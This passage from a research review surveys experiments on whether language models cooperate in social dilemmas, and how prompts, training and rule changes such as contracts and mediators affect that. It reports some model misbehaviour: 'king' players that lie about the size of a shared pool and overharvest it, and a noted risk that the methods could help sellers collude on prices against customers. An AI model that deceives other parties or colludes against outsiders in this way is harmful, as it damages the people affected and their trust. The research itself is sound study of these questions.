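In the harmony game, green is the better choice whatever the partner is likely to do. The reasoning models chose it every time, but the older models chose it only about 60% of the time. The older models' explanations suggest that they were often copying the partner or reacting to its reputation. For example, GPT-4o's stated reason for choosing blue again after both players had chosen it was that blue was safer.

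The newer models did almost as well with their thinking set to the minimum, except for a single round in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to blue to send its partner a message. This suggests that their advantage comes partly from training and not only from longer thinking before each choice. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in their data, size and safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning training also does not guarantee full cooperation, since none of the six open models tested, some of them trained to reason, cooperated fully in the harmony game.

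This skill is worth protecting when researchers try to restore cooperation. The harmony game can detect some damage, but a model that always picks the cooperative option gets a perfect score on it. Researchers can detect that habit only with a game where the option that looks cooperative is worse for both players. The models that Tennant and colleagues trained to maximise total points failed a test of this kind.

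### Partners that reward cooperation and partners that exploit it

The same researchers tested the models against scripted partners in the prisoner's dilemma. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating, while ensuring the model could not outscore it. Without any prompt asking them to be kind, the reasoning models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones over 20 rounds.

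The models' average cooperation rate, about 54%, is a poor target for improvement. If an intervention raised it to 75%, the models would have to cooperate with extortionate partners half the time even if they always cooperated with generous ones, so most of the apparent gain would come from extortionate partners exploiting them more often.

The models differed more in the last round. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3 Flash's choice depended on the information in the prompt about the partner's reputation. Anyone who knows which model an agent uses could exploit these differences.

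A prompt can make a model better at distinguishing between partners. *SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models often defected after calculating the expected value of a single turn. Framing the game as a long one raised a measure of sensitivity to the partner's strategy from 0.53 to 0.80 in a reasoning model, but had little effect on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. This is one of the few prompt experiments in which a trained reasoning model improved by choosing better which partners to cooperate with.

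Information about other people's cooperation can also backfire. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) gave three open models information about a community's beliefs before one-shot games. Under a plain prompt, the models' stated beliefs moved towards those of the majority, but their actions moved away from the majority. When the prompt was instead about the utility of following norms and the community was mostly cooperative, the models reasoned for much longer before defecting than before cooperating. The tests used a single English template, so a different wording might not have the same effect.

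Other prompts work only if the partner resembles the model. Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to their own, and found that such signals can induce cooperation in one-shot games. The models had instructions to maximise their own points. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a model treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose, and expects a match with probability p, then

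expected points from cooperating = 2p

expected points from defecting = p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

Cooperating looks better when p is above 3/4. A critic can reply that the model's choice does not cause its partner's choice, so defecting still earns one point more whatever the partner does. The prompt also depends on an accurate similarity figure. Copies of one model can use it honestly, but agents from different companies would need a reliable way to measure how alike they are. Kundu and colleagues dropped their first wording because the models disagreed about what "similar" meant.

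Models that always cooperate in self-play can stop cooperating when paired with a different model. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their three larger models with one another in the named prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in every round. When they paired any of the three with Llama-3-8B, the pair quickly settled into mutual defection. The larger models were right to stop cooperating, since Llama-3-8B would have exploited them. But their perfect record in self-play did not predict how little they would cooperate with Llama-3-8B, just as GPT-4o's record alone would not have predicted its decline in groups with o1.

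### Why selection removes unconditional cooperators

Users can also change which partners an agent meets, by replacing models that earn little with models that earn more. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 again. Suppose a share x of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and players meet at random. Their average payoffs are

cooperator: 2x + 0 × (1 − x) = 2x

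defector: 3x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 + 2x

The defector earns exactly one point more than the cooperator at every share of cooperators, x, because adding cooperators helps both types equally. If this gap shrinks the ratio of cooperators to defectors by 10% in each period, a population that starts evenly split has only about 0.5% cooperators after 50 periods. The population's average payoff is 1 + x, so it falls from 1.5 points to almost 1, even though each user who switches to a defector gains a point by switching.

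A reciprocator can avoid this because it does not treat everyone alike. The table shows the row player's expected total when the same pair plays repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, so that a game lasts five rounds on average.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 |
| Constant defector | 7 | 5 |

If a share y of the population plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player averages 4 + 6y points and a constant defector averages 5 + 2y. Tit-for-tat scores higher when y is above 1/4, and selection then favours it. Below that share, tit-for-tat players meet each other too rarely to make up for losing the first round to defectors.

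This protection can weaken, because unconditional cooperators in a population of reciprocators earn as much as everyone else and so can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can return and exploit them.

The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the bargaining game Trust-and-Split fit both patterns. Agents trained on the total payoff earned less than greedy agents against either type of partner, so selection would remove them from any mixed population of the two. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment would outperform greedy ones once they made up about 10% of the population.

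### Changing the rules instead of the model

In their benchmark, CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of rules that game theorists have long studied as ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and a non-thinking version of Qwen3-30B. The models again had to maximise their own points, and the options had neutral labels. Every combination of models played together three times in each setting, except under the reputation rules, where partners changed within a game.

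The games were the prisoner's dilemma described above, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. Under repetition, the same players played each other repeatedly and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation rules, players met new partners each round and saw their records. One version of the record showed only what had happened in the partner's own games, and a longer version added the records of the partner's previous opponents.

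A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players know. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If a player's partner has delegated, the player gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner has not delegated, delegating earns the same points as defecting.

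A contract makes players transfer points to one another depending on what they do. Suppose a lone defector must give the cooperator 1.5 points, which leaves each with 1.5. If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the other player defects, a player gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is then the dominant choice, and if both players cooperate, neither has to transfer any points.

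Each model designed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on which to use. Players could then refuse to delegate to the mediator or reject the contract. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, so the scores are shares of the possible gain, not cooperation rates.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
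|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In single games, only GPT-4o cooperated often. It did so about half the time in most games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

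Repetition recovered most of the possible gain in the two games with a simple choice between cooperating and defecting with one partner, but only about a third in the other two. Testing it only in the prisoner's dilemma would have greatly overestimated its effect. Contracts had the most consistent effect across games, with scores between 0.71 and 0.88.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. In the traveler's dilemma, the models did no better under reputation rules than in a single game. They seem to have made little use of indirect reciprocity. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most of the models also defected in at least half of their first rounds, so the records were full of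 defections from the start.

In theory, all these rules can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. The proof for reputation needs the longer record, but models cooperated less with that record than with the short one. The differences in the table therefore come from how well models handle the rules. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when the group had chosen a good plan.

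Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with and without reasoning, both under mediators (0.87 and 0.85) and under contracts (1.06 and 1.14). The most common reasons models gave for their choices under these rules were to maximise their own payoff and to play an equilibrium. Reasoning models can evidently cooperate at a high rate while pursuing a selfish goal if the rules reward cooperation.

Finally, Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among the six models. They started with equal shares and, at each of 1,000 steps, increased the shares of the models that earned more. They left out the reputation rules because changing partners made the same comparison impossible.

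| Rules | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection eliminated the little cooperation there was in single games and made cooperation nearly complete under the other rules. This happened because the models that played badly, usually GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, became rare, not because any model learned.

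Before selection took effect, a model could still score lower by being kind. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Both averages varied widely between repetitions, but they fit the researchers' observation that Claude was sometimes too generous.

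### Who has to agree to cooperate?

Tewolde and colleagues object that prompts and fine-tuning rely on well-meaning users or developers to apply them. Each company can gain by omitting a cooperative prompt, and the selection example shows the result. Interventions that produce unconditional cooperation are the most vulnerable to this incentive.

Changed rules have a similar weakness, because somebody has to provide them. Reputation requires records that nobody can forge and names that a cheater cannot discard. A mediator needs the players' trust and the power to act for them. A contract needs enforcement and a payoff that one player can transfer to another, and Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers are often impossible. An online marketplace can supply most of this for the agents that trade on it, but two agents that negotiate by email for companies in different countries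 may share no platform or authority.

Cooperative prompts depend on the goodwill of every deployer indefinitely, whereas a system of contracts needs only one operator to build it, after which players can join for selfish reasons. Where no such operator exists, training for reciprocity looks more promising than training for kindness, since reciprocal agents can compete with selfish ones.

Better rules can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. CoopEval's traveler's dilemma is framed as two sellers setting prices, and the "cooperative" outcome is that both charge the highest price, which benefits them at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support such collusion.

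### When one player has more power

All the players in the symmetric games above have the same options, but a shared resource often has an owner, a manager or a dominant user. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted a laboratory experiment on such inequality for language models. Four copies of a model share a pool that starts at $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, a player can take up to $30 in multiples of $3. What remains then doubles, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. A player's points in each round are

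amount taken / 3 + amount remaining / 4

A player who takes another $3 gains 1 point but loses 0.75 points of the shared return, a net gain of 0.25. The other three players lose 0.75 points each, or 2.25 in total. Within a single round, a welfare weight above 0.25 / 2.25, or about 0.11, is enough to make restraint the better choice. The game is therefore a much easier test of concern for others than either of Li and Shirado's games.

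Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, all players are equal and choose at the same time. In the second, a boss chooses last and sees what the others took. In the third, a king also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and can lie about it. The table shows how many of the 12 rounds the pool survived, averaged over five runs.

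| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Five of these six models looked reliably cooperative among equals, but only GPT-4o survived every round under an honest king. Across all eleven models in the experiment, the share of runs that lasted the full 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie.

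A king who values later rounds has good reason to hold back. If the others leave $60, the king gets 20 points by taking all of it and 15 by taking none. Taking everything therefore gains 5 points now but forfeits at least 15 in every later round that would have gone the same way. In the surviving runs that Borah examined, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the final round, when they took a large share. Kings played by most other models took too much at once.

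GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a separate test of calculating sustainable amounts, but its pools still collapsed in the first or second round under a king. In another test, o4-mini detected every false announcement, but its groups still failed.

The results show no clear divide between reasoning models and others. o3 and o4-mini are both trained reasoning models, but one did fairly well and the other did worst. Borah counts GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model, which is doubtful, and told all the models to reason before answering. With five runs per version, some averages are very uncertain. For example, o3 under an honest king averaged 7.2 rounds, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4.4.

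Borah did not test any remedies, but the results raise doubts about one that worked among players with equal power. The universalization prompt from Piatti and colleagues' fishery game hardly applies to a king, because no other player can take the whole pool. Telling the models the sustainable amount, as that prompt does, would probably also add little, since many of them could already calculate it. A prompt for a player with special power would probably have to tell it how to use that power.

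### Which conditions the experiments covered

The table lists the main interventions and how widely researchers have tested them. The last column covers tests of other skills, and a dash means no such test is known. The interventions most clearly tested by pairing trained reasoning models with partners other than their own copies are moral stories, long-horizon framing and changed rules.

| Intervention | Source | Models | Games | Counterparts | Other abilities |
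|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities | Abels and colleagues | Three models, reasoning unclear | Public goods, averting a loss, shared resource | Fixed rules | – |
| Personas | Han and colleagues | Direct answers only | Prisoner's dilemma | Copies | – |
| Friendly relationships | Shen and colleagues | Three non-reasoning, one unclear | Shared fishery | Copies | Accuracy in debates, which usually fell |
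| Moral stories | Backmann and colleagues | Nine, three trained to reason | Prisoner's dilemma, public goods | Constant cooperators and defectors | – |
| Norm utility prompt | *Exploit or conform?* | Three open models that reasoned first | One-shot two-player games | Communities with different beliefs | – |
| Similarity signals | Kundu and colleagues | Nine, all prompted to reason | One-shot dilemmas | Partners with a stated similarity | – |
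| Universalization | Piatti and colleagues | Prompted to reason | Fishery, pasture, pollution | Copies | Calculating a sustainable catch |
| Long-horizon framing | *SODE* | One reasoning, one instruction-tuned | Repeated two-player game | Partners with different strategies | – |
| Shorter or altered record | *The Memory Curse* | Seven, two trained to reason | Four dilemmas | Copies, some with longer records | – |
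| Fine-tuning on forward-looking reasoning | *The Memory Curse* | Mistral-7B, prompted to reason | Trained on one dilemma, tested on four | Copies | Mathematics, facts and programming |
| Moral rewards | Tennant and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, no reasoning | Trained on one game, tested on five | Tit-for-tat, another learner, random play | Unrelated prompts |
| Advantage Alignment | Piche and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, no reasoning training | Three games, trained separately | Copies, greedy agents, cooperators, a new learner | – |
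| Changed rules | Tewolde and colleagues | Six, with and without reasoning | Four dilemmas | All six models | – |
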